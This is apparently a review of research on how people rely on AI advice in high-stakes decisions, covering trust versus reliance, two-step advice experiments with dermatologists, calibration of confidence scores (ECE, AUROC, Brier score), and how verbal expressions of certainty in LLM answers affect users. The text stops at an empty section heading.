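# How users interpret AI personas, confidence indicators and fluent phrasing in high-stakes decisions

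## What it means to rely on AI advice well

People who decide on a diagnosis, a loan or a benefit claim increasingly get advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The person usually keeps the final say, on the reasoning that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so the two together could do better than either alone. That only works if the person follows the advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and people often fail to do this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, cite several studies in which the person and the AI together did worse than the AI would have done alone.

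Three cues besides the content of AI advice affect how far people believe it. The first is the confidence indicator, which is any display of how likely the answer is to be right, such as a clinic's skin-image system marking a mole "83% malignant". The second is fluent phrasing. A lender might use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces answers in ordinary language, to explain why an applicant looks like a poor risk. The explanation would read just as smoothly if it gave the wrong income. The third is the persona, the character a system presents through its name, title, tone, warmth or use of "I". A benefits office might give its caseworkers an assistant named "Clara, senior eligibility adviser", whose messages begin "I've looked through this claim for you". Neither Clara's title nor good prose has any bearing on whether the claimant qualifies, but a confidence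 figure does carry information if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right.

### Trust and reliance

In this literature, trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, which they measure by checking whether the decision follows the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that taking the advice is still the best option. People also sometimes trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken.

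The two do move together, though loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendation, which leaves over 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The link was weaker among the 223 dermatologists whom Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied. There, trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. (The paper also gives shares of 24% and 21% for two other measures of reliance, but the test statistics beside those figures imply about 6% and 4%. The larger numbers look like correlation coefficients that nobody squared.)

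Even a trust score that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the advice deserved to be followed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and they conclude that ratings of trust or confidence do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. The dermatologists who reported more trust were more likely to take up correct advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. So when a cue makes people report more trust, someone has to examine their decisions to tell whether those have become better or worse.

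### The advice experiment

Most experiments do this with the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists first used to study advice from humans. Participants look at a case and commit to an answer. They then see the AI's advice, along with any cue under study, and answer again, either keeping or changing their first answer. The researchers know the correct answer and make sure some of the advice is wrong, so they can compare both answers and the advice with the truth. To test a cue, they typically show it to one group and not to another. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this two-step procedure, and 20 used lay participants, which is one reason to look closely at the dermatologists.

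Küper and colleagues recruited their participants in the summer of 2023, mainly through the professional association of German dermatologists. The participants averaged 15 years of experience and were unpaid. Each classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions by placing a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malign"). They then saw the recommendation of an AI system, which the researchers had described as 80% accurate, and could move the slider again. The AI was simulated, and it classified 19 of the 24 cases correctly and five, which the researchers had picked at random, incorrectly. Participants received feedback only at the end. An answer counted as correct if it was at least 61 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one, and anything in between counted as wrong.

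Researchers need the first answer to tell whether correct advice changed a decision or only confirmed it. Without it, they can only count how often the final decision agrees with correct advice. That figure looks good for the dermatologists, at 2,986 of 4,237 cases (70%), but in 2,847 of those cases they had the right answer before seeing any advice.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer. They calculate two rates from the cases in which only the advice or only the first answer is right.

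Relative AI reliance measures how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A high score on one measure means little without the other, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A perfect judge of advice scores 100% on both.

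The dermatologists' 5,352 decisions fall into eight groups:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Role in the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Switched to correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Left out |
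| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Left out |

Relative AI reliance is 10% (139 of 1,384 cases), and relative self-reliance is 86% (487 of 569 cases).

The dermatologists kept their first answer in 86% of the cases where it was right and the advice was wrong, and in 90% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. This is what one would expect from people who mostly left the slider where it was. The second figure is therefore not good evidence of error detection, which means recognising that a particular piece of advice is wrong and not acting on it. The dermatologists gave up a right answer after wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than they corrected a wrong answer after right advice (10%).

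Some of that last gap may come from the scoring. A move from 62 to 58 was enough for a correct "malignant" to stop counting as correct, while a dermatologist on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle band to be counted as right. A finer measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists gave correct advice slightly more weight than incorrect advice. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, and both averages round to a tenth of the way toward the advice.

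### Underreliance as a failure

Researchers have studied overreliance, which is following wrong advice, more than underreliance, which is rejecting right advice when one's own answer is wrong. In Raees and Papangelis's review, thirteen of the experiments measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on people who look things up with conversational AI, points out that underreliance is less studied and can do as much harm. A patient whose melanoma is misdiagnosed as benign is in the same position whether the dermatologist ignored the AI's correct warning or dropped a correct suspicion because the AI was wrongly reassuring.

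Dermatologists rejected correct advice and kept a wrong answer far more often (1,245 cases, including the ignored warnings) than they gave up a right answer because of wrong advice (82 cases). Their accuracy rose from 64% before the advice to 65% after it, while copying the AI every time would have given 79%. Less experienced dermatologists gained no more than the others. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years in the field, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more.

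These results don't show that dermatologists should defer to AI in practice. The study was designed so that the AI was right in four cases out of five, which gave participants many more chances to underrely than to overrely. No patient's care was at stake, and participants saw neither a medical history nor an explanation of the AI's classification. Doctors who know a system only by its stated accuracy have some excuse for discounting its advice. Still, these were experienced professionals who knew the AI's accuracy, and its advice barely affected their decisions. This arrangement would have scored well in an evaluation that measured only overreliance.

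Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, is a common explanation for overreliance. It concerns how someone reached a decision, which the two rates do not record. A loan officer who recalculates the applicant's debts, finds the system's reasoning plausible and approves a bad loan is recorded the same way as one who clicked "accept" after a second. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) objects to measuring reliance by outcomes alone because the two officers need different remedies. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at what people do before they decide, such as how long they look and what they open.

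### When a cue raises agreement and nothing else

When an AI is right more often than its user, any cue that makes the user follow it more often will tend to raise the user's accuracy, even if the user has become no better at spotting errors. The same cue lowers accuracy if the AI is worse than its user. A result such as "explanations improved decisions" therefore needs to be split into cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

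In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 paid participants recruited online. Participants used records of grades, finances and family background to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, on the premise that likely drop-outs would get extra support. Each participant judged 15 students, with AI advice that was right about 73% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so overall they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Among participants who saw the AI's reasons written out as text and had no earlier experience of AI, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%. The written explanations seem to have made these people much readier to follow the advice and left them almost unable to tell whether it was right. The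 analysis was exploratory, and Spillner and colleagues did not test this subgroup comparison statistically, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Other experiments show a similar but less dramatic pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations' effect on whether participants followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as better discernment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance but lowered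 relative self-reliance, though the margins of error on both effects were wide.

### The decision-theoretic criticism

Guo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that reliance should not be judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose a lender's system is right nine times in ten on a certain type of application, and the loan officer alone is right six times in ten. Following the system is the sensible policy, but when the officer follows it and it is wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance. Judging by outcomes also leads to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that people follow the AI too little. Researchers who then sort the errors by the usual definition often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people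 follow the AI too much. The same objection applies to the two rates above, which also sort cases in hindsight.

Their alternative draws on statistical decision theory. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. The concept doesn't apply when the two already agree. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, given everything visible, and picks accordingly. A lower level is underreliance, and a higher level is overreliance.

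According to the published counts, either the dermatologist or the AI, but not both, was right in 1,953 cases. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 221 of these cases (11%) and ended up right in 626. They would have been right in 569 if they had never switched and in 1,384 if they had always switched. Because the researchers had placed the AI's errors at random, there was no pattern in them to learn, and the appropriate rate of switching was almost certainly far above 11%.

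The framework then splits a shortfall in performance into two parts: reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure both against the most that combining human and AI judgement could add. This is the gap between the ideal decision-maker's score and that of the better fixed policy, either always following the AI or always following oneself. Suppose the better fixed policy scores 70 points, the ideal decision-maker 80 and an actual participant 72. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly as often as this participant did, but could choose the best cases for it, would score 78. The participant has then lost 2 of the 10 available points to reliance loss (20%) and another 6 to discrimination loss (60%).

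Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss changes the interpretation of some well-known results. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made them overrely. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some answered before they saw the AI's prediction, while others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

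Asking people for a first answer, as the two-step experiment does, is itself an intervention. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. A caseworker who sees the recommendation as soon as they open a claim has made no such commitment, and may be easier to sway than the participants in the experiment.

The framework has limits, some of which Guo and colleagues state. It treats every decision as a choice between the person's recommendation and the AI's, and does not yet cover answers on a continuous scale. It also cannot show whether people misjudge the AI or themselves. Reliance on long written answers is even harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis point out that existing measures mostly assume advice that a person can accept or reject and that is plainly right or wrong, whereas an LLM's summary of a patient's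 notes can contain nine correct sentences and one wrong one.

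## How people respond to confidence scores

Users who know only that a system is right in four cases out of five can't tell which of its answers are wrong. A confidence score on each answer could help them decide which to follow and which to check more closely. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in 2020. According to a summary in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), participants were more willing to trust predictions with scores above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. Relying more on high-scoring predictions helps only if they are right more often, and Fregosi and colleagues point out that experiments on the question typically assume they are.

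### Where the number comes from

A figure like "83% malignant" can come from several different calculations, which measure different things.

An image classifier gives each diagnosis on its list a raw score, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, usually with a function called softmax. The screen shows the largest number. This output probability measures how strongly the image favours that diagnosis over the others on the list, based on what the classifier learned from its training images. If the patient has a condition that isn't on the list, the numbers still add up to 1, and one of them may still be high.

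A model's raw output probabilities tend to be too high. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, corrected their model's probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of cases with known answers. Suppose the raw score for "melanoma" is 3 higher than the score for "harmless mole". Softmax converts these scores into a 95% probability of melanoma. Dividing the scores by 2 first lowers that to 82% but doesn't change which diagnosis is favoured.

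An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter works much like a classifier's output. In longer text, the probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. "The claimant qualifies" and "She is eligible" can mean the same thing but divide the probability between them, so a low figure may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the claim. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of commercial LLMs often can't get these figures.

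Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Eight matching answers out of ten would give a score of 80%. The score measures how stable the answer is, so if the training data contained an outdated income limit, the model may give the same wrong limit all ten times and score 100%. The method also requires generating ten answers instead of one.

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any LLM, but the percentage is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. However, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which LLMs trained on people's ratings of their answers gave percentages that were more reliable than their output probabilities.

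### Calibration and its formula

In symbols, a score is calibrated if P(right | score = p) = p for every value of p. Real scores scatter across the whole range, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

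Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, c_b the average score in that bin and a_b the share of answers in that bin that are right. The sum runs over all the bins, and 0 is a perfect result.

If a system marks 100 answers 90% and 70 are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) with a single bin is |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. If the system also marks 300 answers 60% and 180 are right, that second bin has no gap, and the overall ECE falls to (100/400) × 0.20 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.05. The 90% label is as misleading as before, although the ECE now looks respectable. The ECE also depends on where the researchers draw the bins.

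Suppose a system gives 100 answers a 90% confidence label, but only 70 are right. A user who trusts the label expects 10 wrong answers and gets 30. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check an answer and two hours to fix an error that nobody caught, checking all 100 answers would take about 33 hours. The caseworker skips the checks because the label implies only 20 hours of repairs, but the repairs take 60. Similarly, a loan officer who would get 80 of 100 applications right alone sees the 90% label, reasonably defers to the system, and gets 70 right.

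Confidence scores that are too low also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system gives 100 answers a confidence of 50% each, but 80 of them are right. A loan officer who is right 65% of the time will overrule the system and get 65 right instead of 80.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful score either. A system that is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70% has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers. To do that, it must give wrong answers lower scores than right ones. The standard measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Guo and colleagues' terms, good ranking helps people follow the AI in the right cases, while scores that are too high or too low overall lead them to follow it too often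 or too rarely.

### How well calibrated current models are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 LLMs, three times each, and asked for an answer and a percentage. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The main measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and saying 25% each time would score 0.1875.

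Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind older Google models. Nearly all the percentages it gave were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also improves with accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the random guesser's. So a poor score alone doesn't prove that a model's percentages are off. Flash-Lite's score does, because it is above 0.25, the worst score a calibrated set of answers can get. The best models' percentages were also off, but in the safer direction. Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often than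 it stated on all four types of question.

A much worse result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities for the other 87 averaged 62%. If those probabilities had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 of the problems, but it solved nine.

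| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513, so the scores were poor estimates of the odds of success. The AUROC was 0.714, which means a mathematician could still have used them to decide which problems to try first, although this result is uncertain because there were only nine successes. The design probably also exaggerates the overconfidence, because the list contained only problems the model had rated at 50% or more, and problems it overrated were more likely to be included. Predicting whether one can solve a problem is also different from judging an answer one has already given. Khaitan and colleagues therefore show that a very capable model can state percentages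 that are badly wrong, but not how reliable a 90% on a diagnosis or a loan recommendation is.

### What misleading labels do to decisions

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence label doesn't fit its advice. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answer. A line in Italian accompanied the advice and described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The puzzles were hard (people in a pilot study got about 26% right). The AI was right on ten. On eight puzzles the label suited the advice, because the AI was either right and "highly confident" or wrong and "slightly confident". On seven the labels were reversed, and on the remaining five the AI was "moderately confident".

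Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and second answers when the labels fitted. When the labels were misleading, it rose by 2 points, which is barely distinguishable from no change.

The paper also calculates one odds ratio for giving up a right answer after wrong advice and another for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Each ratio compares how often people made the mistake with how often they avoided it in the same situation, so a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common.

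| Advice | Label | Mistake | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Highly confident | Giving up a right answer | 0.46 |
| Wrong | Slightly confident | Giving up a right answer | 0.14 |
| Right | Highly confident | Keeping a wrong answer | 0.54 |
| Right | Slightly confident | Keeping a wrong answer | 6.29 |

Overconfident labels made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, though they still usually kept it. Underconfident labels had a larger effect. People with a wrong answer usually accepted correct advice when the system was labeled "highly confident" but usually rejected it when the label was "slightly confident".

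One should not expect a calibrated system to produce the 20-point gain. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%. Fregosi and colleagues instead called each single piece of advice calibrated or miscalibrated. The labels on the eight "calibrated" puzzles were always right, unlike those of any real system. Every participant saw both kinds of label mixed, and nobody worked without labels. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, with different puzzles in each category, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

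Participants rated advice with fitting confidence labels as slightly more useful than advice with ill-fitting ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed which labels were off. The ratings differed more between high-confidence labels (2.48) and low-confidence ones (1.87). The main results could arise even if people couldn't tell which labels fit, because people who simply follow "highly confident" advice and discount "slightly confident" advice will benefit mainly where the labels fit.

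*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did include people who saw no scores. In it, 135 online workers identified objects in 192 blurred images with help from one of three classifiers. About half saw only the classifier's top choice, and the others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, darker for higher confidence. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, which was better than people. It lowered the odds by 23% with the worst classifier and made no measurable difference with the middle one.

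The worst classifier also had the largest calibration error, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its scores misled people. They can't separate this effect from that of its low accuracy, because calibration error and accuracy varied together. Besides conveying confidence, the shaded display gave people more alternatives to consider. With the best classifier, confidence scores made participants less likely to change their answers, but their accuracy still rose, which suggests that they changed answers more selectively. Unlike most professionals, they learned the right answer after every image, so they could find out how reliable the dark green shading was.

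Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which deliberately making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. Exaggeration could plausibly help where people discount good advice too heavily, as the German dermatologists did. But if scores were inflated, the caseworker with the 20-minute checks could no longer use them to decide what to check, and the AI's errors would be more convincing.

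### Clinicians and confidence scores

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment with 28 American health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was 81% accurate. For the first ten images with the AI, they saw only its diagnosis. For the next 30, they also saw its probability for each diagnosis and, in the later rounds, a marked tumour location. After each image they rated their trust in the AI and their agreement with it on five-point scales, and anyone who disagreed gave their own diagnosis. The researchers classed the AI's confidence as high if its top probability was 90% or more, and low otherwise.

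Only low confidence scores had a clear effect. Compared with images that had no score, they lowered trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19, and clinicians took longer over those images. Trust was 0.10 points higher with high scores, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.169). According to the paper's abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but its statistics don't support either claim.

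The claim of overreliance rests on a 1.5 percentage point drop in accuracy with high scores, which the paper reports as statistically significant (p = 0.020). It reports a much larger drop of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the margin of error would have to be about thirty times as wide for low scores as for high scores, but the two margins are nearly equal in the paper's other three comparisons. They would also be nearly equal here if the two p-values were swapped. In that case, accuracy fell on the low-scoring images, perhaps because they were harder, and there is no sign of overreliance on high scores.

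Rezaeian and colleagues analysed right and wrong AI advice together, so even a real drop in accuracy would not have shown how well clinicians detected the AI's errors. Clinicians agreed with the AI less when its confidence scores were low, but they may have been catching errors, rejecting correct advice, or doing some of each. The researchers had an agreement rating and a true diagnosis for every image, so they could have checked whether clinicians disagreed more when the AI was wrong.

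The same gap affects *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI outlines the infected area on a scan. The study showed uncertainty as a coloured map over the scan instead of a single score. The software made 150 predictions for each case, switching off random parts of the network each time, and coloured each pixel by how uncertain the pooled result was. The AI got 2.1% of pixels wrong in the third of cases with the lowest average uncertainty, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.092.

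Nine physicians each reviewed 30 cases, half of them with the map. Their average trust in the AI rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 with the map, and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the three residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. The physicians also rated the outlines higher with the map (3.7 against 3.4), although the same AI had drawn both sets.

If the map improved error detection, trust should fall for bad outlines and rise for good ones, but an average over all the cases can't show whether it did. The map highlighted the faulty area in four (80%) of the five cases in which the AI had plainly failed. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the physicians noticed the failure, and the physicians only rated the outlines and didn't correct them. The quicker reviews are also ambiguous, because the map may have directed physicians to the right spot or reassured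 them enough to stop looking. This matters because Duan and colleagues propose that low-uncertainty cases could go straight to automated measurement. At the threshold they recommend, about one in ten of those cases had an unreliable outline.

Chanda and colleagues measured responses to wrong advice separately. Their 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, each judged 15 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis, an explanation and an indication of its confidence. They agreed with wrong diagnoses 63% of the time in the second round and 67.9% in the third, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the explanation and the confidence indicator were introduced together, this is weak evidence about the effect of the indicator alone.

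In the third round, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis averaged 7.82 out of 10 for images where the AI's confidence was high and 7.69 where it was low. This gap of 0.13 was statistically significant but tiny, and there had already been a gap of 0.07 (7.54 against 7.47) in the second round, when clinicians couldn't see the AI's confidence. Showing it therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the gap. Trust in the AI's diagnosis was also almost the same for high-confidence images (6.95) and low-confidence images (6.96).

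The display may partly explain this result. Clinicians saw the words "strong evidence" or "some evidence" beside individual features of the lesion, but no percentage for the diagnosis. The AI counted as confident if at least one feature scored above 0.7 after temperature scaling, so clinicians had to infer low confidence from the absence of any "strong evidence" label. Showing "55%" next to the diagnosis might have had more effect.

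Clinicians' trust did depend on whether the AI agreed with them. Over the two rounds with AI support, Chanda and colleagues found that trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it didn't. A low confidence score would be most useful when both have made the same mistake, because a clinician who disagrees with the AI already has a reason to look again. But clinicians trust the AI most when they agree with it.

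## How people read doubt and certainty expressed in words

LLMs usually express uncertainty in words rather than percentages. A caseworker who reads "I'm fairly sure the claimant qualifies" or "It's unclear, but she seems to qualify" has to estimate how much doubt the wording conveys. That estimate can be wrong either because the wording doesn't match the model's confidence or because the caseworker misinterprets it.

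### From words to probabilities

People broadly agree on how to rank phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely", but not on the probabilities they express. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* cites a survey in which 23 intelligence officers assigned different values to terms common in intelligence reports, and a finding that German accountants took the probability terms in international accounting standards to mean significantly lower values than American accountants did. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, surveyed 881 native speakers, some of them statisticians, about 29 phrases. The numbers varied widely, even within subgroups. Opposite phrases weren't symmetrical either, so if readers take "likely" to mean 70%, one can't assume that they take "unlikely" to mean 30%.

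According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree well enough on five expressions to build standard scales from them: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". LLMs often use looser ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
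| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty certain" are 28 percentage points apart, though few writers would choose carefully between them. The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gaps between neighbouring phrases are imprecise. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

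### When the wording doesn't follow the model's confidence

An LLM can write "I am sure" without assigning its answer a high probability. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found only a moderate correlation between the doubt a model expresses in words and its semantic uncertainty. Semantic uncertainty is roughly how much the meaning of the model's answer varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. They also note that LLMs often sound assertive when they are wrong.

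Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge whether an LLM's answer is right. They recruited 301 American adults online, showed each of them 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers had calculated from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. All three models are now old.

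The first 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The participants' estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so it contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations mostly did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Developers train LLMs on people's ratings, and people prefer detailed explanations, so the models may learn to write convincing text. Alternatively, once a model has selected an answer, it may generate the explanation that best fits that answer.

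### Low, medium and high confidence

The other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated confidence made participants think the answer was more likely to be right, for all three models and both types of question. The data were over 100 times more probable if each step had an effect than if it had none.

The phrase alone may not explain all of this. The researchers had asked the models to explain why they were or weren't sure, so the low-confidence versions also tended to contain weaker arguments. One of them argued weakly for answer A and then said the correct answer was D.

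Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the phrase and the answer, in about nine words. People were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the bare phrase, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, with moderate evidence that there was no real difference. A caseworker who finds a three-paragraph answer more believable than a one-line answer is therefore responding to length, which was not a useful sign of accuracy in this experiment.

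### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The phrases in that experiment were unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher. The table compares the model's own confidence with people's estimates, using the two measures from the discussion of calibration. Lower calibration error (ECE) and higher AUROC are better.

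| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default text | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence closed 65% of the AUROC gap between people and model for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM2 and 51% for GPT-4o. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE was 0.203, which closed a little over a third of the gap on each measure. That is still a real improvement from changing a few words, but the method requires access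 to the model's internal confidence.

Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also had to answer them, and matched wording made no difference to their accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but mostly lacked the knowledge to choose a better one. They chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the LLM was right in 39% of the same cases.

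### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

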